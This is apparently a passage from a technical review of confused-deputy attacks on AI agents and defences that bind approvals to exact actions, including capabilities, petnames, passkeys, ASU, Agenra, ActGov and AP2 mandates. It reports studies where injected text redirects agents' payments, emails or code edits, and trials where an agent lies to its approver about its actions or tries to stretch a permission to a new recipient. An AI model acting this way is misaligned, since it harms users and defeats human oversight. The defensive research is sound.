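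The mix of tasks can also determine the headline figure. Babu and Indukuri's 26 percent is an average over 60 tasks that they chose to be difficult. Suppose that in some office 2 percent of requests fit several records equally well, 3 percent depend on timing and 10 percent involve shared names. With the error rates in their table, an agent that always acts would reach a wrong target in

$$0.02 \times 1 + 0.03 \times 1 + 0.10 \times 0.2 = 0.07,$$

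or 7 percent of cases. Babu and Indukuri themselves warn against reading their rates as estimates of how common the problem is in real use.

The experiments also score agents differently. Kong and colleagues scored a written judgement, while Wu and colleagues recorded whether the agent completed a transaction. Models in ScamWorld often expressed doubts and then paid, so a benchmark that scores only what a model writes could miss unsafe actions. Seip and colleagues checked the final state of the computer, and Chen and colleagues compared each answer with the genuine one. Such checks can also expose errors that the agent never mentions.

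Comparisons within one test are more reliable than the rates themselves, because both versions of an agent face the same tasks. They are good evidence that an exact contact lookup or a check just before acting can prevent errors that a more careful prompt may not. The size of the benefit is less certain. Jiang and colleagues tested their defence on the same 14 pages they had used to demonstrate the problem. Chen and colleagues created their impostors by altering genuine answers, which they say is no substitute for using independent attackers.

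## What the theory of naming and authority says

The agents in these experiments usually had permission to do what they did, but a stranger influenced which target they acted on. Computer scientists use the term *confused deputy* for a program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who has less.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

The standard account is Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a loss of data about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a file in its own system folder, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in that folder, which also held the company's billing records.

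A customer entered the name of the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The customer did not have permission to change that file, but the compiler did. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which checked the compiler's permission and opened the file. The debugging output then replaced the billing records.

Hardy describes several repairs that don't work. The compiler can't refuse to write to other folders, because customers have good reasons to put output there. Checking for the billing file's name would leave other sensitive files in the folder exposed. Tymshare eventually let a program state whether it was using its own permission or the customer's, so a request made with the customer's permission would have failed. But some programs soon needed more than two kinds of permission, and the mechanism didn't extend easily to things other than files. At one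 point the rule for opening a file contained fourteen logical operators.

### The same roles in an AI agent

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) gives a general definition. Let $U$ be the party that makes a request, $D$ the deputy, and $(o, r)$ the right $r$ to use the object $o$. A confused deputy occurs when $D$ exercises that right because of $U$'s request, although

$$(o, r) \notin \mathrm{Priv}(U) \quad \text{and} \quad (o, r) \in \mathrm{Priv}(D).$$

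The table applies this to an agent that pays invoices it receives by email.

| Role | At Tymshare | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deputy | The compiler | The agent |
| Deputy's authority | Permission to write in the system folder | Access to the user's bank account |
| Party with less authority | The customer | The stranger who wrote the invoice |
| Name that party supplies | The billing file's name | An account number |
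| Result | The company loses its billing records | The user's money goes to the stranger |

Researchers disagree about who counts as $U$. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) compares the agent's permissions with those of the authenticated user. Its example is an employee who has an agent look up salaries the employee isn't allowed to see. The invoice case doesn't qualify under that definition, because the user is entitled to spend the money. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition, under which a stranger can use the user's authority through text. This definition fits substitution attacks better, because the user never chose the account.

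Surapani and colleagues also point out that, unlike in Hardy's case, a model's decisions are probabilistic, authority is spread across people, agents and services, and the attacker's request arrives inside a document or an email instead of as an explicit command.

The hidden links in GhostApproval closely match Hardy's story, because a hostile project's author supplied a path and the assistant followed it with the developer's permissions. An agent that emails the wrong Alex through its own misreading is not a confused deputy, because nobody with less authority supplied the name.

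Developers can easily recreate Tymshare's mistake. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public code of three agent toolkits: LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's payments toolkit. All three can limit which tools an agent may use, but none checks by default whether the agent may use the particular values in a call. In a demonstration with a simulated payment system, LangChain's default software carried out a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. A check against a list of verified accounts stopped the same call.

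### References that carry authority

Hardy's solution was the *capability*, a reference that identifies an object and carries the right to use it. *Thinking About Capabilities* (Shapiro, 2004) traces the term to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn. The compiler would hold a capability for its statistics file and receive another from the customer for the debugging output. The customer has no capability for the billing file, so they can't pass one to the compiler, and typing the file's name would have no effect.

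The alternative is *ambient authority*, which a program uses without selecting it. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) compares it to a world of doors without keys, where each door opens automatically for people who are allowed through. A program with ambient authority can't keep the customer's permissions separate from its own.

A file picker shows how a capability removes the second lookup. If a photo editor that needs one picture receives a path, it has to ask the operating system to look it up, using permissions that may cover all the user's files. With a picker, the operating system shows the files and the user clicks one. The system then opens that file and gives the editor a reference to it, like the open file handles described earlier. The editor never uses a path and needs no access to other files.

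The editor therefore acts on $R(n, t_a)$, the file the user clicked, whatever happens to its name afterward. The click also serves as the approval, so the user doesn't see a separate prompt. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas, applies the same idea to Hardy's compiler. In its version, a separate launcher with limited authority opens the debugging file and passes the open reference to the compiler.

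### Revocation

Miller and colleagues describe a way to revoke access granted through a capability, though they agree with the common objection that the capability itself can't be taken back. Suppose Alice wants to give Bob temporary access to Carol. She gives Bob a capability for a forwarder, a small program that passes his messages on to Carol, and keeps the ability to turn the forwarder off. When she turns it off, Bob's capability becomes useless, as does any copy he has given to others.

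This is a good way for an approval to end, because Bob's next request fails instead of reaching someone else. But Alice should not be able to point the forwarder at a new target, because that would turn Bob's capability into a stale handle.

### Confinement

Another objection is that capabilities can spread to programs that should not have them. In 1984, Boebert argued that a system based only on capabilities could not keep secrets from leaking. In his example, a program with low security clearance has a capability to write to a low-security file, and stores that capability in the file. A program with high clearance reads the capability from the file and can then write secrets where the first program can see them.

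Miller and colleagues reply that Boebert's argument assumes programs can send capabilities wherever they can send data. Most capability systems keep the two separate, so reading a file's data gives a program no capabilities. They accept that the argument holds for systems that can't distinguish capabilities from data. That exception matters for agents because a secret link that opens a document for anyone who has it is a capability in the form of text, and a language model can copy it into an email like any other text.

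In a post to a cryptography mailing list, *Capability Myths Demolished*, Frantz (2015) quotes Jerry Leichter's complaint that the original paper "cheats a bit" by answering objections with extensions to the capability model. The complaint is partly fair, because the replies work only for some kinds of capability. But Redell described the technique behind Alice's forwarder in 1974, and Miller and colleagues list many working systems of the kind they defend.

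### Existing software

The hardest objection to capabilities is that most existing software finds things by name. Miller and colleagues don't answer it directly, though they note that Unix's open file references are close to capabilities. Hardy wanted capabilities to be the foundation of a system, and warned that adding them to traditional mechanisms sometimes combined the disadvantages of both. He reported that his own capability systems were usually smaller than conventional ones, because capabilities replaced many special-purpose mechanisms.

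Few developers can rebuild their systems from scratch around capabilities. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, call traditional capability designs awkward because programs have to pass every capability through long chains of functions. Surapani and colleagues reviewed agent frameworks and found none that enforces the capability approach from end to end.

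### Capabilities for a model that writes text

A language model produces text, so it can't hold an unforgeable reference itself. The software around it has to connect the text to an object.

Odersky and colleagues have the agent write short programs in a restricted version of Scala. A program that summarises a set of contracts, for example, receives a document database and one output file. The model refers to the file by a variable that the user's software has already connected to that file, and the compiler rejects code that tries to use anything else. The protection depends on how narrow each capability is, because a capability for a whole folder still lets the program choose a file by name. Surapani and colleagues make the same point about a capability for an entire email service, which would cover both people named Alex.

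Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, let the model keep using names but check each call against permissions stored where the model can't change them. Before the agent reads any of a project's files, their system, CapScope, uses the user's request and the list of filenames to predict which permissions the task will need. It then sets those as an upper limit and gives each helper agent only some of them. The helper that runs tests can't edit source code, so hostile text in the test results can't make it do so.

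They tried this on five small programming repairs, with hostile instructions hidden in the project.

| Permissions | Attacks that took effect | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| One policy for the task, shared by all helpers | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The comparison with the shared policy is the most informative, because both systems adapt permissions to the task. Dividing the permissions among helpers prevented most of the attacks that succeeded under the shared policy. It took longer but didn't reduce the number of repairs. Bouras and colleagues trace the attacks that still succeeded to permissions that were too broad or that hostile text had led the system to grant. CapScope can't stop an agent from misusing a permission it legitimately has. The study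 used only one model, and five small repairs are weak evidence about large projects.

### Zooko's triangle

A capability lets software reach the right object, but a person still needs a way to recognise it. Zooko Wilcox-O'Hearn argued in *Names* (2001) that a naming system is unlikely to offer names that are secure, decentralised and meaningful to people all at once. A name is secure in his sense if an attacker can't make a lookup return the wrong object, and decentralised if no central authority controls it.

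| Kind of name | Meaningful to people | Secure | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain name | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hash of a file or a public key | No | Yes | Yes |
| Word that anyone can redirect | Yes | No | Yes |

Anyone can check a file against its hash without asking an authority, but nothing in a file proves that it should have a name such as "report", so somebody has to decide which file gets that name. *Zooko's triangle* is a conjecture that Wilcox-O'Hearn wrote he had not proved. He added that anyone claiming a counterexample should begin by stating the rule for who owns a name.

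That rule also determines what "secure" means. A lookalike domain is secure in this sense because the lookup correctly leads to whoever registered it, but a paper quoted in Bruce Schneier's blog post *Petnames* (2006) cites phishing as evidence that domain names are not secure. The 2001 essay is about whether $R(n, t)$ gives the correct result, while the later paper is also about whether that result is the object $u$ that the reader has in mind.

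The triangle also helps explain why package registries are hard to decentralise. *Federated package management* (2025) draws on its writer's years of work on the problem and describes a recurring constraint. Developers need readable package names, so without a central registry they lose the assurance that a familiar name leads to the genuine package.

### Petnames

A *petname* is a private label that a user attaches to a secure identifier. *Pet Names* distinguishes it from a nickname, which the identifier's owner chooses and anyone else can copy. For each user, petnames and identifiers must match one to one. "Alex" fails this test in an address book with two people of that name, but "Alex in finance" and "Alex in sales" would pass. If a stranger writes under the name Alex, the software finds no petname for the stranger's address and can warn the user.

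*Petnames*, by Lemmer-Webber, Miller and colleagues, describes how this could work on a phone. When a caller is unknown to the user but known to one of the user's contacts, the phone might show the contact's name followed by the name that contact gave the caller. If two branches of a pizza chain call under the same company name, the phone adds a number to the second to distinguish them.

Close's *Petname Tool* lets people write a note about a website, such as "small payments", which their browser displays whenever they return. On sites without a note, the browser displays "untrusted". A fraudster can choose a fake site's address and everything on its page, but not the user's note.

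Users still have to notice when the note is missing, and the evidence on company names in browsers suggests that many won't. Close anticipated this and proposed that browsers send passwords automatically, and only to the recognised site. Passkeys work in much the same way in the tests described in the next section. The tool also can't help with a site the user has never visited. The paper Schneier quotes mentions only informal experiments in support of petnames, so it's unclear how many substitutions petnames would prevent.

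An agent's approval dialog could show the user's own label beside the exact account or address. The agent must not be able to change those labels, or a stranger could persuade it to give a new account the label of an old one.

### Claims to have escaped the triangle

A petname system combines all three properties by pairing two names, a secure and decentralised identifier and a meaningful label. Wilcox-O'Hearn listed this arrangement as an option in his original essay, so it is consistent with the triangle and not a counterexample to it. However, the label is private, so it means nothing to strangers and a company can't advertise it.

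Namecoin challenges the conjecture more directly. It records readable names on a shared ledger, and whoever registers a name first owns it. *Revisiting Zooko's triangle* argues that such systems don't disprove the conjecture, because the three properties are matters of degree. Namecoin has a clear ownership rule, as Wilcox-O'Hearn asked, and it meets his definition of security as long as nobody can rewrite the ledger. But a stranger can register a company's name before the company does. An approver who recognises the name would then approve the wrong owner, even though the lookup worked correctly.

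### What counts as the same object

The condition for a sound approval requires three objects to be the same, which raises the question of what "same" means. Let $f(x)$ be the property of an object $x$ that the approver relies on. Two objects are then the same for the purposes of the approval when

$$x \sim y \iff f(x) = f(y),$$

and a sound approval requires $u \sim R(n, t_a) \sim o$. The table gives four possible choices of $f$.

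| What the approver relies on | Example | Suitable identifier | When the approval should lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | A script someone has inspected | A hash | After any edit |
| Owner | Updates from a trusted publisher | The publisher's public key | When someone else gains control of the key |
| Location | A shared folder for weekly reports | A path on a particular computer | When the folder moves |
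| Role | Whoever currently heads the finance department | An entry in the staff directory | When the company abolishes the post |

An edited document can count as the same object or a new one, depending on what the person who approved it relied on. A lawyer who approves the wording of a contract relies on its contents, while a manager who lets an agent add notes to the minutes of a weekly meeting relies on the document's location. A capability for the file remains valid after edits, so it suits the manager but not the lawyer.

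When a supplier changes banks, its account number changes but it still owns the account. An approval tied to the old account lapses, which inconveniences an honest supplier. An approval tied to the supplier could continue, but only if someone confirms that the new account belongs to that supplier. Criminals exploit this situation by falsely announcing a change of bank. It is safer to check with the supplier through contact details the user already has than to rely on the announcement.

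An updated online service is a harder case because the user can't inspect its code. The user generally has to rely on the owner, but a company can sell a service along with its domain and keys. The identifier then stays the same while control passes to people the user never chose to trust. An approval to handle confidential data might reasonably lapse after a sale, even if an approval to provide weather forecasts need not.

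Software can also combine properties, as GitHub's lockfile does with a component's owner and contents. Each added property rules out more substitutions but causes more requests for approval.

If software accepts each new version because it closely resembles the previous one, it can eventually accept something entirely different from what the user approved, as with the documentation tool in Chen and colleagues' study. Checking for similarity is therefore a poor substitute for checking for equality, and software that tolerates small changes should compare each version with the one the user approved.

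As a compromise, Close's Petname Tool usually recognises a site by the organisation named in its security certificate and the authority that issued the certificate. The user's label therefore still works when a company replaces its keys or uses a second domain, but the user has to trust that the authority checked the organisation properly.

### Influence over the choice

An attacker may be able to influence which object the deputy chooses even when the reference is secure and identity is defined correctly. Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities can't prevent this in general. They consider an attacker who wants to change certain protected data, and they call a program free of confused deputy attacks if, for each piece of that data, either the attacker can't affect its final value or the attacker could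 have written that value directly.

Capabilities prevent attacks in which the attacker supplies the reference, as Tymshare's customer did, but not those in which the deputy already holds the capability and the attacker influences how the deputy uses it. In one of the paper's examples, a trusted program writes one of two numbers to a protected location, depending on a value the attacker controls. Similarly, an agent might hold a capability for each Alex's inbox, and a stranger's message might affect which one it selects. Both capabilities are genuine, so they don't prevent the agent from sending the report to the wrong Alex.

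Rajani and colleagues show that capabilities would prevent every attack if trusted programs never held a capability for anything the attacker wanted to change. They acknowledge that this restriction would make their programming language useless for almost all practical purposes. For example, an agent couldn't pay the user's bills if it could never hold a capability for the user's bank account.

They also prove that *provenance tracking* can prevent all these attacks in their model. The software labels each value with the least trusted source that influenced it, and blocks untrusted values from affecting protected data. It also has to track indirect influence, such as when a stranger's value determines which of two instructions the program follows.

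This is difficult to apply to a language model, because any text it reads may affect anything it writes afterward. Under strict tracking, every choice an agent makes after reading a stranger's email would count as untrusted, including the choice to pay a genuine invoice. Rajani and colleagues allow exceptions for legitimate influence. For instance, a compiler's customer should be able to affect the bill by submitting a longer program, but not by overwriting the billing file.

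The proofs can't establish which exceptions are safe in an agent's everyday work, so someone has to decide. They can guarantee that a payment reaches the account the agent selected, but only experiments can measure how often the agent selects the account the user meant and how often an approver catches a wrong selection.

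## Tests of approvals tied to the exact action

*Effect binding* makes an approval valid only for one action on one target. Websites and banks used the idea for logins and payments before anyone applied it to AI agents.

### Logins tied to a domain

A *passkey* replaces a password with a pair of cryptographic keys. The user's device holds the private key, and the website holds the matching public key. WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys, sets out how the device proves that it has the private key. As Kodathala and colleagues describe it, the site sends a *challenge*, a value it uses for only one login. The browser puts the challenge in a record together with the *origin*, which includes the domain the user is really visiting. The device then produces the signature

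$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_k\bigl(a,\ H(\text{challenge}, \text{origin})\bigr),$$

where $k$ is the private key, $a$ is information the device adds, and $H$ is a hash function.

Suppose a user opens a convincing lookalike of their bank's site. The browser compares domains exactly, so it finds no passkey for this one and the login fails. Even if the lookalike obtained a signature over the bank's challenge, the signed record would contain the wrong origin, and the bank would reject it. None of this depends on the user noticing the fake. A user can override a password manager's failed match by typing the password, but they can't type a passkey's private key into a web page.

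This protection fails if the site also accepts a password, since the lookalike can show a password prompt instead. It also covers only the login, so an agent that has logged in to the real bank can still pay the wrong person.

### Payments tied to an amount and a payee

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets standards for *strong customer authentication*, the extra proof of identity that banks request for many online payments. Its chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* contains a rule called dynamic linking. The payer must be able to see the amount and the payee, and the resulting authentication code must be specific to both. Let $m$ and $p$ be the amount and payee the customer agreed to. The bank may accept the code for a payment of $m'$ to $p'$ only when

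$$(m', p') = (m, p).$$

If a customer approves a €240 payment to Anna Keller's account and malware then changes the account number, the approval code no longer matches the payment. The code doesn't reveal an account number that was already wrong when the customer approved it, because the payment still matches what was approved. Payee name checks are meant to catch that mistake.

The rule is harder to apply when a company pays many bills at once. A question submitted to the European Banking Authority (EBA) concerns how the code for such a batch can be specific to the total amount and the payees, as required, when a file may contain thousands of account numbers. A hash solves the technical problem, because one short value can cover a list of any length. The list then can't change after the approval, but nobody will have read thousands of account numbers before approving it.

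### How an effect-bound approval works

Kodathala and colleagues extend the payment rule to other tool calls in a test system named ASU, short for Agent Step-Up. The agent has to send its calls through a *gateway*, a program on a separate computer that the agent can't control. An approval then takes six steps:

1. The gateway resolves the target as far as it can. It turns relative file paths into absolute ones, for example, and puts domains in their encoded form.
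2. It writes the call in a standard form. Software can write the same call in different ways, such as with its fields in another order, and each version would have a different hash. A standard called the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS) removes these differences.
3. It shows the user a card built from the call itself. Any explanation from the agent appears in a separate box marked as untrusted.
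4. If the user agrees, a passkey on their phone signs a challenge that contains the hash of the call and an identifier for this approval.
5. The gateway carries out the call it stored in step 2, whatever the agent has sent since.
6. It marks the approval as used, so nobody can use it again.

Write $\Delta$ for the resolved call, including every argument, the user, the session and an expiry time. The hash that the phone signs is

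$$h = H(\mathrm{JCS}(\Delta)).$$

Suppose the user approves sending the quarterly report to Alex in finance, and the agent then submits that approval to the gateway to send the report to Alex in sales.

| | Approved call | Later call |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Send an email | Send an email |
| Recipient | alex.finance@example.com | alex.sales@example.com |
| Attachment | Quarterly report | Quarterly report |
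| Hash | $h$ | $h' \neq h$ |

Only the recipient has changed, but the hash is completely different, so the signature doesn't cover the later call. The agent has to ask for approval again, and the new card shows the address in sales. Because the hash covers every argument, even a small correction to the subject line would require a new approval.

Showing the approver fewer of a call's arguments is riskier. Kodathala and colleagues tested a card that showed only the payee and amount, as payment systems do, although the gateway still tied the approval to the whole call. A simulated approver who sometimes overlooked differences let through 20 percent of attacks with this card and 6 percent with the full one. The shorter card left out an email's text and any extra recipients, both of which can do harm.

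In scripted trials, approvals tied only to a session or a run let through every change made after the user had agreed, while ASU, whose approvals name the exact call, let through none. Kodathala and colleagues say this was expected, since such an approval can't authorise a different call.

They also checked the design with Tamarin, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. The main guarantee depends on three assumptions: the user decides from the card and not from the agent's explanation, nobody else can register the user's first passkey, and the web page shows the same call that the phone signs. When they removed any one of these, Tamarin found an attack. The last assumption is needed because a passkey device signs the challenge without displaying what it means, so the user has to trust the page.

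Showing the approval card on a phone instead of the agent's own computer made no measurable difference. The two did equally well in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the three exceptions came from standing permissions. But none of the tests gave the attacker control of the computer's screen, which is when a separate phone should help.

### Checking again when a web page acts

A gateway can store an email and send it later, but a web page assembles its own request when someone presses a button. The page's owner also writes the button's label, which may not describe what the button does. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser that reads the real destination, recipient and amount from the form behind the button. The browser displays them in its own window frame, where the page can't alter them.

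After the user agrees, the browser inspects the outgoing request. If the recipient or amount differs from the approved one, the browser cancels the action and asks again. This is the same comparison as in the European payment rule, made when the request leaves the browser. It ignores page changes such as a rotating advertisement, unlike the check before acting in *Atomicity for Agents*, which looked for almost any change to the page.

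Irshad and colleagues compared their card against no confirmation at all and against an ordinary dialog that repeats the button's label. The figures combine 293 runs on five models.

| Confirmation | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed | Prompts per legitimate task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% | 0 |
| Button's label | 72% | 77% | 1.00 |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% | 0.94 |

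The ordinary dialog was almost useless because it repeated the attacker's words. The zero in the last row shows that the software flagged or cancelled every attack in the set. It does not show that a person would have refused them, because no people took part and the simulated user refused every action that the card flagged as high risk. The set contained 13 attack scenarios, and two models accounted for 248 of the 293 runs. Irshad and colleagues leave a systematic test of pages that change after approval to future work.

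### A permit for one exact call

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a language for writing agents' permissions. The language's central program is written in Lean, in which a computer can check proofs. In the paper's example, an agent is allowed to send Alice a public summary of a private report, but only once. Each result the agent produces gets its own permanent identifier, called a *value handle*, and the content it refers to can't change.

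A reviewer can issue a permit for one call. The permit records the operation, the value handle used for each argument, and the actual contents. Write $\mathrm{sig}(c)$ for this record of a call $c$, $\Pi$ for the permits issued so far, and $U$ for those already spent. The call can go ahead only if

$$\exists\, p \in \Pi \setminus U \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathrm{sig}(p) = \mathrm{sig}(c).$$

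The call must also pass every other rule, so a permit can't authorise sending the private report itself. The software moves $p$ into $U$ before it runs the tool, and the permit stays spent even if the tool fails. This can be a nuisance, but the software may not know whether the message went out, and reusing the permit could send it twice.

Shivakumar and colleagues prove that every call that needs a permit uses one that matches the call exactly, was issued by a reviewer earlier in the same task, and has not been used by any other call. The proof goes through the possible steps one at a time. Issuing a permit only adds a new one, only an allowed call can use up a permit, and no step makes a used permit usable again.

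The theorem assumes that only trusted software can issue permits, stored values never change, the comparison is exact, every call goes through the monitor, and the monitor handles one call at a time. A real system must meet all five conditions for the theorem to apply. If the agent could reach the mail service by another route, for instance, it could bypass the permits.

Suppose the reviewer approves sending a summary stored as value 7. The agent then runs the summary tool again and gets identical text, which the software stores as value 9. The old permit doesn't cover value 9, so the agent needs a new one. A plain hash of the text would have been the same for both values.

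The stricter rule makes sense if the reviewer relied on where the text came from. The property $f(x)$ that the reviewer relies on, as used in the earlier discussion of identity, then includes both the text's contents and its origin. A summary from the approved tool and an identical text from a stranger's document differ only in origin. If only the wording mattered to the reviewer, the second request is redundant and adds another prompt.

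### Where the target came from

Effect binding preserves the agent's choice of target, whether good or bad, while rules about a target's origin are meant to catch bad choices before anyone approves them.

Agenra lets an application fix in advance how the agent must obtain an address. In the example, Alice's address must come from a specific field in a specific directory lookup. If a later lookup returns a different address, the software stops trusting both addresses for the rest of the task. A web page can't supply the address by claiming to be the directory. But if an attacker has changed the directory before the first lookup, the software follows its rule and still sends the report to the wrong person.

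The policy that Shivakumar and colleagues tested required the summary to come from the summary tool but didn't restrict which document the tool read, so a summary of the wrong document could pass. Adding a rule about the tool's input prevented this without blocking any of the six legitimate ways to complete the task.

The Verifiable Action Card uses a simpler rule that marks an outside recipient as high risk unless the address or its domain appears in the user's instruction. This catches a stranger's address that contains the colleague's first name. The card never blocked a legitimate action in the tests, but those tasks either had no outside recipient or named the recipient explicitly. People often write "email Alex" and expect the agent to find the address. The card would mark such a request as high risk, and the simulated user would have refused it.

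Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, sort targets into more categories. The table simplifies their rules.

| Where the target came from | Response |
|---|---|
| The user's request | Allow, if the task permits this kind of action |
| A tool's result, with a clear link to the task | Allow, on the same condition |
| A tool's result, without a clear link | Escalate |
| The model's own text | Ask for approval, with some exceptions |
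| Untrusted content | Refuse |

The acceptable origins also depend on the target's purpose, so an origin that is acceptable for a calendar guest may not be for a payee. A language model drafted the rules from examples of normal tasks and attacks, and people reviewed them. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, then checked whether any combination of categories would violate a set of safety requirements.

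The solver's guarantee applies to the categories, but another step has to assign each target to a category. ActGov uses a language model to judge where an argument came from. If the model mistakes a stranger's address for one the user supplied, the solver will correctly apply the rules for the wrong category.

Zhang and colleagues tested four models on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer set of tests in which agents often have to take legitimate targets from outside content. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 3 to 7 percent of AgentDojo cases and 4 to 11 percent of AgentDyn cases. With ActGov, no attacks succeeded on AgentDojo and at most 0.7 percent did on AgentDyn.

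Tying approvals to the exact action reduced task completion modestly on familiar tasks and severely on unfamiliar ones. The next table shows how many ordinary tasks DeepSeek V4 Pro completed with no attacker present.

| Test set | No defence | Rules built for this set | Rules built for the other set |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 88% | 76% | 22% |
| AgentDyn | 77% | 60% | 10% |

Even the results in the middle column may be too favorable. AgentDyn has 60 user tasks, and the published completion rates are possible only if the test used all 60, so some of the tasks used to build the rules were probably also used to test them. A company that gave its agent a new tool would get results closer to those in the last column until someone extended the rules to cover it.

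### Mandates that several companies can check

When an agent buys something, the shop and the payment companies also need to know what the user approved. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard for giving them this information. According to its overview, AP2 was announced in September 2025 and later donated to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys.

In the specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the shop signs the finished order, and the agent passes it to a *trusted surface*, a display that no language model controls. The user sees the order there and signs two *mandates*. One tells the shop that the agent may buy these items, and the other tells the payment companies that it may pay for them. Both contain the hash of the shop's signed order $C$. If someone presents a mandate with a different order $C'$, verification fails because

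$$H(C') \neq H(C).$$

The two mandates also can't diverge, since both refer to the same order. The checks must run in ordinary code even if a company uses a language model to communicate with the agent.

Mandates need a standard form for the same reason ASU's calls do. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of a shopping standard that works with AP2, requires JCS for them. UCP's ordinary requests don't need JCS, because the recipient immediately checks the signature against the exact bytes it received.

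A signed mandate protects only the terms it contains. In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) used Tamarin to examine AP2 and three other payment protocols, treating a wallet's approval as protecting only the details it explicitly covers. Across 86 cases, they found 40 new inconsistencies between what users authorise and what can happen, and 46 that were already known or used to calibrate the method. Each step in a purchase can be valid even when the overall result is not, for example because two messages refer to different stages of the order. They reported the problems to the developers and checked ten of them with working code or detailed simulations. In each case, they identified the missing link and verified a corrected model.

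The other problem is that valid signatures don't guarantee that a purchase reflects what the user wanted, as Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Mandate*. If the agent chose the wrong shop and the user signed without noticing, every company will correctly confirm that the user consented. The record of that consent may make it harder for the user to dispute the payment.

### Models as approvers

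Some agents already send approval requests to another language model. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 current models from nine companies in this role. Each judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that differed slightly from what the user might expect. The models first saw only the agent's description of the action, then saw ASU's card.

| What the model saw | Attacks refused | Harmless requests refused |
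|---|---|---|
| The agent's description | 30% | 0% |
| The card built from the call | 98% | 16% |

Every model did better with the card than with the description. The worst model caught 90 percent of attacks with the card, while the best caught only 52 percent with the description. A description can leave out an extra recipient, and even a highly capable model can't detect the omitted detail from the description alone.

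Most of the refusals of harmless requests came from a flaw in the test. To avoid using real content, Kodathala and colleagues had put placeholders where the messages and files should have been, and the card displayed them. Of these 103 refusals, 88 cited a placeholder, often objecting that it was not the report the user had asked for. Without those 88, the refusal rate for harmless requests would have been about 2 percent. The flaw can't explain the high catch rate, which would still be 92 percent if every attack refusal that mentioned a placeholder counted as a miss.

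Even a 2 percent refusal rate for harmless requests could matter in daily use. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, a model with these rates would refuse about 20 harmless requests for each attack it caught. The true number may be lower, because the harmless requests in the test looked unusually suspicious.

Models were weakest when the card plainly showed a substituted value that seemed plausible, refusing 88 percent of those cases. A model can compare a card with the user's written request, but if the user wrote only "Alex", the request doesn't show which Alex is right. The experiment's roughly 6,000 decisions cost $8.48 in total, so a model's review costs very little. Microsoft's design for action-bound approvals, which Kodathala and colleagues also examined, doesn't accept a model's output as human approval.

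These results are about models only, since the study tested no people.

### A signed path and a changed file

A hash covers only the text that goes into it, so if that text is a file path, the approval covers the path but not the file. Suppose a user approves running a script at a path, and a colleague replaces the script before the gateway acts. The signed call still matches exactly because its text hasn't changed. In the notation of the soundness condition, $n$ is the same, but $R(n, t_x)$ may differ from $R(n, t_a)$.

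ASU resolves symbolic links before it computes the hash, but only when the program that carries out the call runs on the same computer as the gateway, because a gateway elsewhere can't determine where a link leads. In the scripted trials, swapping a link after approval never worked against ASU. Those results don't cover a file whose contents change at the same canonical path.

To close this gap, the approval can include a hash of the file's contents:

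$$h = H\bigl(\mathrm{JCS}(\Delta),\ H(c)\bigr),$$

where $c$ stands for the contents at the time of approval. The software then opens the file once, checks the contents against $H(c)$, and uses those same contents for the action. Agenra avoids the problem for data inside a task, because the content behind a value handle can't change. But its permit can't stop an email provider from giving Alice's address to someone else.

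### Standing permissions

People don't want to approve the same weekly email 50 times a year, so most designs let one approval cover several actions. ASU offers an "allow similar" option after an approval. Under this option, only the amount, up to a cap, and some free text can change. Recipients, accounts, paths and web addresses stay fixed. The permission covers one tool in one session, for a limited number of uses.

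Even this narrow permission had mixed effects. In one scripted attack, the agent tried to extend an earlier permission to a new recipient. When the narrow permission was available, the attack's success rate fell from 20 percent to zero for the simulated approver who sometimes overlooked details, but rose from 30 to 70 percent for a careless approver, because one click also approved the later uses.

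AP2's *open mandate* lets an agent shop while the user is away. The user signs a set of limits, such as a budget and the permitted payment methods, and the agent later signs an order that meets them. These limits are the only description of the target, so if they don't identify the shop, the approval doesn't determine who receives the money. AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. To stop one permission from paying for several orders, it also forbids the agent to present another open mandate until the agent has received a rejection of the last one. This rule depends on the shopping agent obeying it, but the specification elsewhere treats that agent as a potential attacker.

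A permission can also widen later. In Agenra's example, Shivakumar and colleagues raised the number of times the agent could send the report from one to two. All the old workflows still worked, so the change would have passed an ordinary test. But the agent could now send the report twice if a reviewer issued a second permit, although the task allowed at most one delivery.

### Accurate displays and mistaken readers

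A trusted display helps only if the approver relies on it. Kodathala and colleagues replayed 609 combinations of a normal AgentDojo task and an attack, with the agent lying about what it was doing. For a simulated approver who compared the display with the task, ASU's card reduced the attack success rate from 54 to 3 percent. For an approver who believed the agent's explanation whenever it appeared, the rate stayed at 54 percent because the card included it. Removing the explanation lowered that rate to 5 percent.

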